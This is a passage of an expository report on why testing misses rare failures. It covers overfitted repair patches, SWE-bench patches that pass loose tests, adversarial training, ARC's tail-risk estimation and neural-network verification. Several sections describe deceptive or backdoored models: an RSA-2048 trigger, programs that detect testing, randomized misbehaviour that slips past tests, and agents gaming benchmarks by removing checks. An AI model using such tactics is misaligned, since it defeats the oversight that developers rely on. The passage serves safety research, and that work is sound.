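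Another option is to test only the winner on 30,000 fresh inputs. That works if the office will stop when the winner fails. If it moves on to the next perfect scorer until one passes, it has started a second search. In the example, if the first search used 10,000 tests, the program it finally accepts is faulty about 95 per cent of the time. To allow for k attempts, the office needs ln(k/δ)/ε fresh tests for each one.

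### When search favours a rare failure

In the table, the search neither favours nor penalises the fault, because it cannot distinguish a flawless program from a faulty one that passed every test. The odds that the chosen program is faulty therefore depend on how common each kind was among the candidates. If the score counts only correct answers, a rare failure slightly lowers a program's average score, by p.

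This changes if the fault improves something that the score does measure. Suppose a program checks for a dangerous condition that arises on 1 input in 10,000, and removing the check makes the program faster. If the extra speed raises the score by 0.001 and the missing check lowers it by 0.0001 on average, the search will tend to remove the check. The designers could reject every program that fails a test, but this only protects checks that at least one test triggers.

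When a program has several checks for rare conditions, a faster but faulty version that passes every test almost certainly exists. Suppose a program has 20 checks, each for a different condition that arises on 1 input in 10,000, and the search uses a fixed set of 10,000 random tests. On average, 7.4 of the 20 conditions never arise in the tests. A search for speed can remove the checks for those conditions and keep a perfect score, but the resulting program fails on about 7 inputs in 10,000. Only about one set of tests in 10,000 would trigger every check.

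Safety checks slow real programs down. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes how the Swift language checks every array access and every arithmetic operation that could overflow, and stops the program if a check fails. Programmers who want to avoid the slowdown usually have to turn off the checks for a whole loop or program. The paper's tool removes a check only after proving it can never fail. A search guided by tests removes a check if it never failed on the tests, which is a much weaker condition.

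Similar shortcuts have appeared in searches that use language models to speed up code. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) reports that some agents replaced a complete search with an approximation that returned wrong answers in the right format. *LLM-Powered Code Analysis and Optimization for Gaussian Splatting Kernels* (2025) found signs that an evolutionary search for faster graphics code may have overfitted to its test input after many iterations.

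A preference for short programs can have the same effect as a preference for speed. If handling a rare case takes ten extra characters, or 80 bits, the usual weighting by length makes the correct program about 10²⁴ times less likely than the one that omits the case, before either is scored. An enumerator that returns the shortest program with a perfect score will leave out the code for the rare case unless a test includes it.

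### Early program repair

Automated program repair gave researchers the first large collection of programs that passed their tests but were still wrong. A tool such as GenProg produces a patch, which is a small edit to the faulty program. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the tests, and overfitted if it passes them without properly fixing the fault.

Most of the plausible patches that repair tools produced in the 2010s were overfitted. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a 2015 study by Qi and colleagues, which found overfitting rates of 92 to 98 per cent for three tools, and a 2018 study by Le and colleagues, which found rates of 73 to 81 per cent on two sets of C programs. For Java, *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) examined 84 plausible patches by hand and judged only 11 correct, with 12 undecided.

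Many of these patches removed something that the tests did not cover. According to *Astor* (2018), most patches from GenProg and two similar tools avoided the fault by deleting functionality. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) cites a study of 998 faults in which overfitted patches often broke functions that had few tests. In that study, test suites that covered more of the code led to better patches.

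*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis by Long and Rinard in which plausible but wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When a tool accepted an early plausible patch, enlarging its search space could reduce the number of correct repairs.

### Stronger tests for accepted patches

Language models now write much better patches, but the tests used to check them still miss many faults. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real problems from Python projects. An AI agent writes a patch for each problem, and the benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed it.

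In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) rechecked the accepted patches of three agents. When they ran all the developers' tests, 7.8 per cent of the patches failed (68 of 877, according to Wu and colleagues). Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests that would pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' patch, or the reverse. These tests showed that 260 patches (29.6 per cent) behaved differently from the developers' patches.

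A difference in behaviour is not always an error. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not classify the other 51, often because the problem description did not specify what the program should do. They estimate that about 11 per cent of all accepted patches are wrong, assuming that errors are spread evenly among the patches that behave differently.

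One of the incorrect patches disabled a safety check in the mathematics library SymPy. The check was meant to reject points with imaginary coordinates, but it also rejected ordinary points when users turned off automatic evaluation. The developers corrected the check, while the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. With that patch, SymPy accepted ordinary points again but also accepted imaginary ones. No test in the benchmark used an imaginary point with evaluation off.

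In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps more systematically. They first generated tests for code that the developers' patch affected but the existing tests did not run. Then they had a language model write subtly wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, and added tests that rejected those patches. They ran the stronger tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025.

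The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8 per cent. The top agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent. In one task, a program had to pass a database password to another program as text, but the original test used only passwords that were already text. Twenty-five patches passed that test but failed when the password was a number. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, Yu and colleagues attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that missed edge cases.

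Stronger tests can also reject good patches. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required details specific to the developers' own solution, and the researchers had to revise or remove those tests. Without those 53 tasks, the tests still reject 1,683 patches, or 15 per cent. These percentages count patches with at least one detected fault. They do not measure how often users would encounter the faults, some of which may be common in use and others may need a very unusual input.

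A harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests. The best agent had solved only 46 per cent of SWE-bench Pro, yet the stronger tests lowered the average score on 150 of its tasks by 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

Repeated selection against the same tests seems to add more wrong patches than right ones. Wu and colleagues had language models repeatedly revise their patches on 449 tasks, guided by tests from a generation tool called e-Otter++. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of patches that passed these visible tests rose from 229 to 251, and the number of those that failed hidden tests rose from 50 to 64. This was a net gain of 8 patches that passed the hidden tests and 14 that failed them. With GPT-4o, the net gains were 9 and 13. The samples are small, and a different revision procedure might do better.

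Loose tests also affect agent training, because the tests supply the score that training raises. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) found 5,351 training tasks whose tests were too loose and strengthened the tests for 4,909 of them. Each new set of tests had to accept the correct reference solution and reject the original faulty program.

### The cost of random testing for trained agents

Rare failures are also hard to find in neural networks that control a vehicle or a robot. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind measured how many random tests it took to find a failure in simulation. They tested five agents that drove a car around randomly generated tracks and five that had to keep a humanoid body standing. Any collision with a wall counted as a failure for the driving agents, as did a fall for the humanoid agents. The table gives the median results.

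| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure by random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes with a learned failure predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time to find a failure by random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

A developer would have had to run more than 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent needed for training, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the humanoid fail even once. Someone who ran fewer could easily have concluded that the agent never fell.

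The failure predictor is a network that estimates the chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the track's shape or the body's initial pose. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the researchers trained the predictor on records from earlier in each agent's training, when failures were common. To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

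The method assumes that a finished agent fails in ways similar to its earlier versions. A simpler approach, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, relied on this assumption even more. It took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the humanoid. For one agent it found none, because the agent had learned to handle those cases.

The predictor also helped the researchers choose between agents. They tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, taken from different points in training. After random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the choice among them was arbitrary. Testing guided by the predictor chose a version that was more than three times as reliable. It also reduced the episodes needed to estimate a failure rate to within a factor of three, from 11,000 to 750 for driving and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid.

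### When a rare input becomes common

All these calculations assume that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the tests. The purchasing office's second routine loses the cheapest bid only when ten bids arrive in descending order of price, which almost never happens in random lists. If the office switches to software that exports the most expensive bids first, the same routine loses the cheapest bid on every list of ten. Its original test score was accurate for lists in random order.

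Suppose the mix of inputs changes between testing and use, but no input becomes more than k times as common. A program that fails at a rate of ε in testing then fails at a rate of at most kε in use, so the same guarantee needs k times as many tests. With k = 100, the search through a million candidates needs 16.8 million tests instead of 168,000. If some inputs occur in use but never in testing, k is infinite and no number of tests can give the guarantee.

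*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a faulty program whose failure rate depends almost entirely on the choice of inputs. The program computes softmax, which turns a row of numbers into probabilities, and processes each row in fixed-size blocks. If a row does not fill its last block, the program should fill the spare places with minus infinity so that they get a probability of zero. The faulty version fills them with 0, which gives them a share of the probability.

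The fault has no effect on a row of 256 numbers, which leaves no spare places, but a row of 3 numbers exposes it. The program failed none of 10 tests with regular sizes, 6 of 10 with sizes chosen to be awkward, and 13 of 30 with a random mixture. Sarkar planted this fault himself, basing it on a known kind of mistake, so the experiment does not measure how often language models make it.

In a larger audit, *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) tested 2,638 programs written by language models and taken from a public collection. Each program was meant to replace a standard operation on a graphics processor, and the collection recorded a speed-up for it. The usual test runs these programs on a few ordinary random inputs of one size. The audit also used other sizes, lower numerical precision and inputs that contained infinity or NaN, the marker for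 an undefined result such as 0/0.

Of the programs, 1,639 (62 per cent) failed at least one of these tests. The most common fault, found in 868 programs, was mishandling NaN and infinity, usually by replacing them with an ordinary number. The ordinary random inputs never contain these values, but they appear when a calculation goes wrong, and a program that hides them lets the error spread unnoticed. Excluding this test, 1,132 programs (43 per cent) still failed at least one other. Shah and Shrestha acknowledge that some programmers may never have meant their code to handle NaN, but argue that a replacement should behave like the original. They do not report whether the faults made the programs faster.

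Someone who knows about a rare failure can also make it happen often. A clerk who learned of the fault in the sorting routine could put the bids in descending order whenever he wanted the second-cheapest firm to win.

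## Finding and estimating rare failures

A clerk can exploit the sorting routine with a single list that breaks it. The purchasing office could look for one before adopting the routine. Random testing takes 3.6 million lists on average to find the fault, but a tester who tries ascending order, descending order and equal prices will find it within three tries.

### Training on failures that an adversary finds

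Paul Christiano proposed making this kind of search part of training to prevent catastrophes, failures so bad that developers will not accept even one in real use. His proposal relies on a catastrophe detector, a procedure for judging whether an output is unacceptable for a given input. The detector can be slow and expensive, such as a panel of experts, because developers need it only during training. For a self-driving car, the panel can judge thousands of invented situations before the car ever drives, even though it would be too slow to consult each time the car needs to brake.

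In the ideal version, training works like this:

1. Run the program on every possible input and apply the detector to each output.
2. If an output is unacceptable, add that input to the training data with a penalty, and retrain.
3. Repeat until no unacceptable output remains, then start using the program.

If the learner needs at most T such examples to find a program without catastrophes, the process stops within T rounds. The first step is difficult because it takes about 10³⁰ runs per round if the inputs are 100 bits long.

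Adversarial training replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary, which may be another program or a group of people called a red team. The adversary proposes inputs and gains a point for each catastrophe it causes, while the program loses one. Both train on the results. The developers stop when the adversary has failed N times in a row, and then have to hope that the real world will not produce a bad input that the adversary missed.

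The detector must judge the program's decision as well as the outcome. Otherwise no program would pass, because an adversary that can invent any situation can invent one where disaster follows whatever the program does. A capable program may also produce harmful outputs that look harmless to people. Christiano proposes having people and AI systems judge the outputs together, as a team more competent than the program being trained.

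Ziegler and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, tested adversarial training on language models. One model continued short stories, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which someone was injured. The researchers first trained the classifier on an ordinary set of stories, then attacked it in three ways: people looked for failures unaided, people rewrote passages with the help of a tool, and software paraphrased earlier successful attacks. They then trained the classifier on these attacks.

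This tripled the time people needed to find a new failure without the tool and doubled it with the tool, from 13 to 26 minutes. The classifier's performance on ordinary stories did not get worse. Still, one attacker using the tool would find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, compared with 37 before. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* explains that the original aim was a system that never produced an injurious continuation, as far as the researchers could tell. The project did not achieve this.

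### How many attacks are enough

The number of failed attacks needed to trust a program depends on how well the adversary guesses where failures lie. Let q be the distribution of failing inputs, meaning the inputs that occur in use and make the program fail. Let g be the distribution from which the adversary draws its attacks, and suppose that for some number a,

g(x) ≥ q(x)/a for every input x

All of q's probability lies on failing inputs, so at least 1/a of g's probability does too. If the program can fail at all, each attack therefore has at least a 1/a chance of succeeding. With a = 10, 29 failed attacks without a success are enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the program never fails. The number is the same whether the program would fail once in a thousand uses or once in a trillion. Random testing would need about 3 trillion tests to rule out a failure rate of one in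 a trillion at that confidence.

If the sorting routine's only fault is the one with descending lists, an adversary that picks ascending order, descending order and equal prices equally often has a = 3.

A similar result covers the choice among K programs that also differ in usefulness. Suppose the learner can try the programs in a simulation, where catastrophes do no harm, and must then commit to one. Let ordinary rewards lie between 0 and b, and let a catastrophe cost 1/τ, where τ is a very small risk tolerance. To come within ε of the best program with probability 1 − δ, a standard method needs a number of trials that grows as

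K (b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ) / ε²

The learner can instead draw dangerous inputs from g and scale down the penalty for each catastrophe, because g makes it more common than it is in use. If the learner also caps the penalty at a(b + ε), the number of trials grows as

K (b + a(b + ε))² ln(1/δ) / ε²

With b = 1, ε = 0.1, a = 10 and a risk tolerance of one in a million, the cap reduces the squared factor from about 10¹² to 144. Dangerous programs can still be identified, because an average penalty of at least b + ε before the cap stays at least that large afterwards. A program with such a penalty has a payoff at least ε below that of a program that earns nothing and causes no catastrophes.

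The result requires that the learner know the distribution of inputs in use, that at least one candidate never cause a catastrophe, and that the guess be within a factor of *a* for every program and every input. The last condition is hard to meet in a large search, where nobody has looked at most of the programs. The failure predictor that Uesato and colleagues built for driving and humanoid agents was a guess of this kind, but they had no guaranteed value of *a*.

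### What a perfect search can find

Opt, the imaginary box that maximizes any function at low cost, solves the adversary's problem completely. For a program p, let

U(x) = 1 if the detector rejects p's output on x, and 0 otherwise

One call to Opt returns an input x with the highest possible U. If U(x) = 1, the developers have found a failure. If U(x) = 0, no input of that length makes the program fail.

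It is harder to find a program that has no failing input. Developers would like Opt to return the program that maximizes

W(p) = −(highest U(x) for program p over all inputs x)

But computing W for even one program requires a search over all inputs. If W calls Opt for that search, W can't itself be passed to Opt, which accepts only functions that an ordinary program can compute. A brute-force search would avoid this problem, but each evaluation of W would then take about 10³⁰ runs for 100-bit inputs.

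A comment on Christiano's post describes this limit in terms of complexity theory. Opt can answer questions like "Is there an x such that …?", which belong to the class NP. Finding a safe program requires answering "Is there a p such that for every x …?", which belongs to the class Σ₂P. Most theorists believe that Σ₂P contains harder problems than NP.

Alternating between two ordinary searches could require more calls to Opt than Christiano's limit on extra compute allows. Opt would find the best program on the bad inputs known so far, then find a bad input for that program, and repeat. Each new input might rule out only one program, so the number of rounds could approach the number of programs.

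The fallback is to choose a program by any method, use Opt to search for an input on which it fails, and refuse to run the program if it finds one. In the worst case, the developers have no program to run, which is safe but not useful.

Another commenter doubted that this would work on a deceptive program that behaves well because it is being tested. Christiano replied that if the program behaves badly on any input, Opt will find that input, and if it behaves well on every input, there is no problem. His reply assumes that a single program can detect bad behaviour on every input, because Opt needs such a detector for its search. The commenter doubted that people could write one, and Christiano hoped to get it mostly by using Opt again. The tested program's behaviour must also depend only on its input. If it can read a clock that Opt does not control, it can pass the search and still misbehave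 later.

### Inputs that no adversary can produce

A real adversary is much weaker than Opt. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an online post that develops Christiano's ideas, shows this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two unpublished primes. A program could multiply two numbers from its input and misbehave only if the product is RSA-2048.

Multiplying the primes takes a tiny fraction of a second, but no known method can recover them from the product in a reasonable time. An adversary therefore cannot produce the input, so adversarial training cannot correct the behaviour. If someone publishes the primes years later, the input may well turn up in use. Opt would have found the input in one call, because checking whether two numbers have the right product is easy.

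The same trick works with any condition that is easier to recognize than to create, such as convincing news from a future date. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant a backdoor in it that no efficient test of its outputs can detect.

A program can also evade an adversary without a trigger, by misbehaving at random. Suppose it behaves well with probability r on each run, and it faces m tests followed by n uses. The chance that it passes every test and then misbehaves at least once in use is

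rᵐ (1 − rⁿ)

This is highest when rⁿ = m/(m + n). If a program with that value of r passes its tests, it will still misbehave in use with probability n/(m + n). If there are as many tests as uses, the probability is one half. Reducing it to 1 per cent takes about 100 times as many tests as uses, which is impractical for a product with millions of users.

### Describing bad inputs instead of producing them

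Relaxed adversarial training makes the adversary's task easier by letting it describe a kind of input instead of supplying an actual input. Such a description, for example "the text contains the prime factors of RSA-2048", is called a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges whether the program would misbehave on inputs that fit the description, and training penalizes the program if it would.

Christiano sets two conditions for the descriptions. It must remain fairly easy for a program to behave acceptably on all of them, and if the program misbehaves on any, the adversary must be able to find such a description easily. The description "an input that would make the program want to kill everyone" breaks the first condition because it assumes the bad behaviour, so every program fails on it.

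*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests that developers could allow such descriptions if they took their probability into account. The penalty for a program would then be the highest value, over all descriptions d, of

P(d holds in use) × P(the program misbehaves, given d)

Suppose the overseer puts the chance that the factors appear in use at 1 in 10,000 and is sure the program would then misbehave. The penalty is 1 in 10,000, even though nobody has seen the factors. For a good program, the description that assumes murderous intent adds almost nothing to the penalty, because such an input is very unlikely to exist.

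The overseer cannot run the program on the factors either. It has to examine the program's internals and recognize that they multiply numbers and compare the product with RSA-2048. This requires tools that can read a network's internals without being fooled by a deceptive network.

The overseer in this scheme is an amplified copy of the program, for example one with human help, so a fault in the program may also corrupt its overseer. One proposed remedy is to use an earlier version that the developers trust. When that version finds a fault, the developers search the saved versions for the first one with the fault and retrain from the version just before it. The post presents this as a research agenda and reports no experiments with it.

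### Estimating the probability of an unseen failure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is working on ways to estimate the probability that a program fails on inputs from a given distribution, even if researchers have never seen it fail.

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that an estimate of how likely a program is to act catastrophically may be wrong by a large factor and still be enough to distinguish a deceptive program from a harmless one. A deceptive program has to work out whether it is being tested, and it will occasionally mistake a test for real use. If that happens once in a trillion tests, a red team will probably never see it. But catastrophic actions are complex, so a harmless program is far less likely than that to take one by accident.

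ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compared four ways to make such estimates, using small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was a harmless one: the model ranking a particular token first as the continuation of a random text. For each of eight kinds of text, the researchers picked 256 tokens whose probability of ranking first was between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They knew the true probabilities from much larger samples. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, with which plain sampling would nearly always estimate zero.

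Two of the methods used importance sampling, which makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. If D is the distribution of inputs and g is one that favours failures, then

failure rate under D = average, over x drawn from g, of [D(x)/g(x) if x fails, and 0 otherwise]

Suppose the purchasing office tests its routine on the descending order half the time and on a random order the other half. About 50 of 100 tests will fail. Each failure counts as 2/3,628,800 instead of 1, because the descending order comes up 1,814,400 times as often as it would if every test used a random order. The average over all 100 tests is 1 in 3,628,800, the true failure rate.

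ARC's two importance samplers built g automatically. One raised the probability of each input token according to how much that token tended to increase the target's score. The other took a random walk through whole texts, which let it exploit combinations of tokens, as when a target scores highly only if the last two tokens match.

The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which doesn't require a failing input. They ran the model on ordinary texts, fitted a distribution to its internal activations or output scores, and calculated how much of that distribution would give the target the highest score. One method split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumed that the parts were independent. It could then pair any first part with any second part, so 65,000 runs produced more than 4 billion artificial sets of activations. The other method, which was the simplest,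 fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Both importance samplers gave better estimates than the method that split the activations, which beat the normal distribution. The normal distribution was barely better than using one well-chosen estimate for every token. Of the two samplers, the token-by-token method was better on small models and the random walk was better on larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

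Importance sampling, like an adversary, needs to find failing inputs, which can be infeasible. ARC's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that code. Jacob Hilton, who worked on these experiments, argued in a talk called *Low probability estimation* that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising, although the best other methods currently outperform them.

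The experiments do not show how well any of these methods would detect a deliberately hidden trigger. They also used texts made of independently chosen tokens. A filter could easily block a dangerous one-token output, but real catastrophes would more likely involve long outputs or a series of actions.

### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates rare failures from near misses. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a dangerous request many times and then comply once. The elicitation probability of a request is the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A request with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 probably won't produce the behaviour in one test, but it is riskier than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

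Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. For large n, Jones and colleagues assume the relation

ln(−ln Q(n)) = c − k ln n

where c and k are constants. They base this on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies record highs and lows. To find the constants, they fit a straight line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

For example, suppose Q(100) is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005 per cent, and Q(1,000) is e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent. The exponent halves each time n grows tenfold, so the forecast for the worst of 10,000 requests is e⁻²·⁵, or 8 per cent, and for the worst of 100,000 it is 29 per cent. A test of 1,000 requests might therefore show no failures even though the forecast is that some requests in a larger set will fail often.

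The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 requests for each. The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent when the researchers extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000.

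Some of the other forecasts missed by much more. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the requests, averaged 2.4, or a factor of about 250, and underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the extrapolation. Most of the experiments used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to compute but only a proxy for useful instructions.

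The method assumes that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that risk rises smoothly towards the most dangerous ones. If a program misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, no other request comes close to triggering the failure. Its elicitation probability can then be zero on every test request, which leaves no data for fitting the straight line used to extrapolate.

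### The matching sampling principle

ARC now hopes to estimate failure rates by reasoning from a network's weights, with little or no sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a form of adversarial training. Let M be a model, D a distribution of inputs, and C a catastrophe detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. One process adjusts D to raise the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x drawn from D, while another adjusts M to lower it. Both processes need an estimate of this average, and sampling is a very slow way to get one when catastrophes are rare.

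Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, and the network's structure makes them independent. If each holds on one in a million inputs, all three hold together on one in 10¹⁸. Seeing this happen would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the three rates roughly and multiply them. This works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

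The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that methods of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling. It says that every type of network has an estimator that receives the network's weights and an explanation of their structure. The explanation may be at most a constant factor longer than the weights. For any chosen tolerance ε, the estimator must then meet three requirements:

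- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what an average over those inputs would achieve.
- It is mechanistic, which roughly means that it never assumes that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones.

ARC has no formal definition of the last requirement, but it gives an example. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and a simple analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs, and the network outputs 1 on all of them. Sampling would put the average near 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ unless the explanation included a reason to expect 1 on the other inputs too. This caution matters for a network that has learned to behave well on tests.

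Under the requirements stated so far, the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into a context and a remainder, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over random contexts. The explanation can't depend on which context is drawn.

The argument for the principle is that large deviations have reasons. Suppose a simple analysis predicts that a circuit with 100-bit inputs outputs 1 on 50 per cent of them, but the true figure is 49 per cent. If all the bits mattered, a gap that size among 2¹⁰⁰ inputs would hardly ever arise by chance. Perhaps some parts of the circuit share inputs in a way that the explanation can include. Or perhaps only ten bits matter, in which case the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations. ARC has not proved that every deviation fits one of these cases.

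### Results on small networks

The clearest success so far for ARC's approach is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). It studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution. MLPs are simple networks in which each layer combines the outputs of the previous layer and applies a fixed function to each result.

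Their algorithm calculates how the distribution of values changes from one layer to the next. Suppose a value z is standard normal and the next step replaces it with max(z, 0). The new average is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which can be calculated without sampling z. The algorithm also tracks how values vary together and how far their distribution departs from a normal one, using numbers called cumulants. Using more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

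Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that, for networks with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, the algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and applies when the target accuracy is high enough. In experiments with n = 256, the advantage was around 1,000-fold with two hidden layers and 10- to 100-fold with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

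The algorithm was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. In one test, the event was a value above 3 in the last hidden layer, and the algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its error stayed below 30 per cent for probabilities of around 1 in 570,000, and it beat all the other methods tested for probabilities down to nearly 1 in 57 million. Sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695.

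These gains are in the number of arithmetic operations. In the researchers' code, most of the running time went into other steps, though they expect better engineering to fix that. They also used the estimates to train a network with 8 units per layer to imitate one with 16. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees hold only for random weights.

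The method doesn't yet cover trained networks, which are the ones that matter for catastrophes. Training gives the weights structure, and the estimator would need an explanation of that structure. ARC hopes to build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. *Competing with sampling* reports partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where training changes only the output weights.

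*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by one of ARC's researchers, says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into an explanation. It says that continued failure to do so would be a huge red flag. Deep networks, narrow networks and realistic inputs are also open problems. ARC has started a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

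Watching the training may be necessary because of another result from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from the code than from the program's inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, studying the finished network would not reveal how it works. A record of the training might reveal it, but a buyer who receives only the weights would not have that record.

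### The missing adversary

One objection to this programme is that its formal statement leaves out the adversary. In ARC's original plan, a process adjusts the distribution D to make catastrophes more likely, whereas the matching sampling principle uses uniformly random inputs. An estimator could therefore meet all the requirements and still miss a failure that depends on a difference between testing and use. For example, the sensors might report four significant figures in use but only three in the tests, or an attacker might send a secret signal that never occurs at random.

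*Competing with sampling* replies in part that a generative model can turn random bits into realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals. If the generator counts as part of the network, the principle applies to the two together. But someone must still choose the generator, and if it never produces the secret signal, the estimate will miss that failure.

ARC's earlier work on rare events suggests using a distribution broad enough to give every input that could occur in use at least a tiny probability. If no input were more than 10²⁰ times as common in use as under this distribution, an accurate estimate of 10⁻³⁰ for the failure rate under the distribution would guarantee a failure rate below 1 in a billion in use. No sampling method could directly measure a rate that low, so this approach depends on a kind of estimator that ARC has not yet built for trained networks.

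For the RSA-2048 case, ARC wants D to be able to represent inputs that nobody can generate, such as texts that contain the factors. ARC does not promise accuracy for every possible context, which *Competing with sampling* calls "too much to ask for". The 2026 overview adds that developers can learn about ordinary inputs from samples, because nobody chooses those inputs to fool the system. This answers the worry about ordinary data, but not the worry about inputs chosen by an attacker.

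### Proofs about neural networks

A formal proof covers every input in a stated range, so it does not require choosing a distribution. Developers can treat the model and the detector as one large network and try to prove that its output is never 1. A successful proof gives the same assurance as a call to Opt that finds no failing input.

Many networks consist of units that compute max(z, 0), where z is a weighted sum of earlier values. Fixing which units have a positive z reduces the whole network to a linear formula, and standard methods can find its highest value. But k units can have up to 2ᵏ such patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. The general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

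Practical verifiers save work by calculating bounds. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a network subtracts one copy of max(x, 0) from another. The output is always 0, but a verifier that bounds each copy separately calculates a range of 0 to 1 for both, so it can prove only that the output lies between −1 and 1. If it treats negative and positive x as separate cases, it can prove that the output is always 0, because both copies are 0 in the first case and x in the second. Each such split tightens the bounds but doubles the number of cases.

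In 2017, researchers used methods of this kind to prove safety properties of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 units and five inputs, and the proofs covered whole ranges of sensor readings. Verifiers can now handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually prove only that small changes to one image will not change the classifier's answer.

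Large language models are far beyond the reach of formal verification. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. A verifier would also need a formal definition of a harmful answer. If another network supplied that definition, the proof would show only that this network never flags an answer as harmful. The model could still give harmful answers that the network misses.

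## Programs that predict well and carry a hidden bias

A catastrophe detector can reject an output only if someone can recognize it as bad. But people may have to act on a program's prediction long before they learn whether it was right. Two programs with the same perfect record can still give different answers to the next question.

### Two predictors with the same record

Suppose the purchasing office wants to predict whether a bidder will finish a job on time. It has records of 5,000 finished jobs, none worth more than $10 million. Program A estimates the chance of delay from the firm's workload and the size of the job. Program B gives the same estimates for jobs up to $10 million, but for larger ones it predicts that Alder will finish on time and every other firm will be late. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two programs after the office has consulted its records:

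P(A | records) / P(B | records) = P(A)/P(B) × P(records | A)/P(records | B)

Both programs give the records the same probability, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay at the prior odds (the odds before any data), P(A)/P(B). Records from another 5,000 small jobs would not change them. Only the result of a large job can change them, and the office may have to award a large job before it has seen any such result.

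Using program B can also keep its bias hidden. If the office gives all its large jobs to Alder and Alder finishes them on time, B's record stays perfect, and nobody learns whether the other firms would have been late.

### Solomonoff's prior

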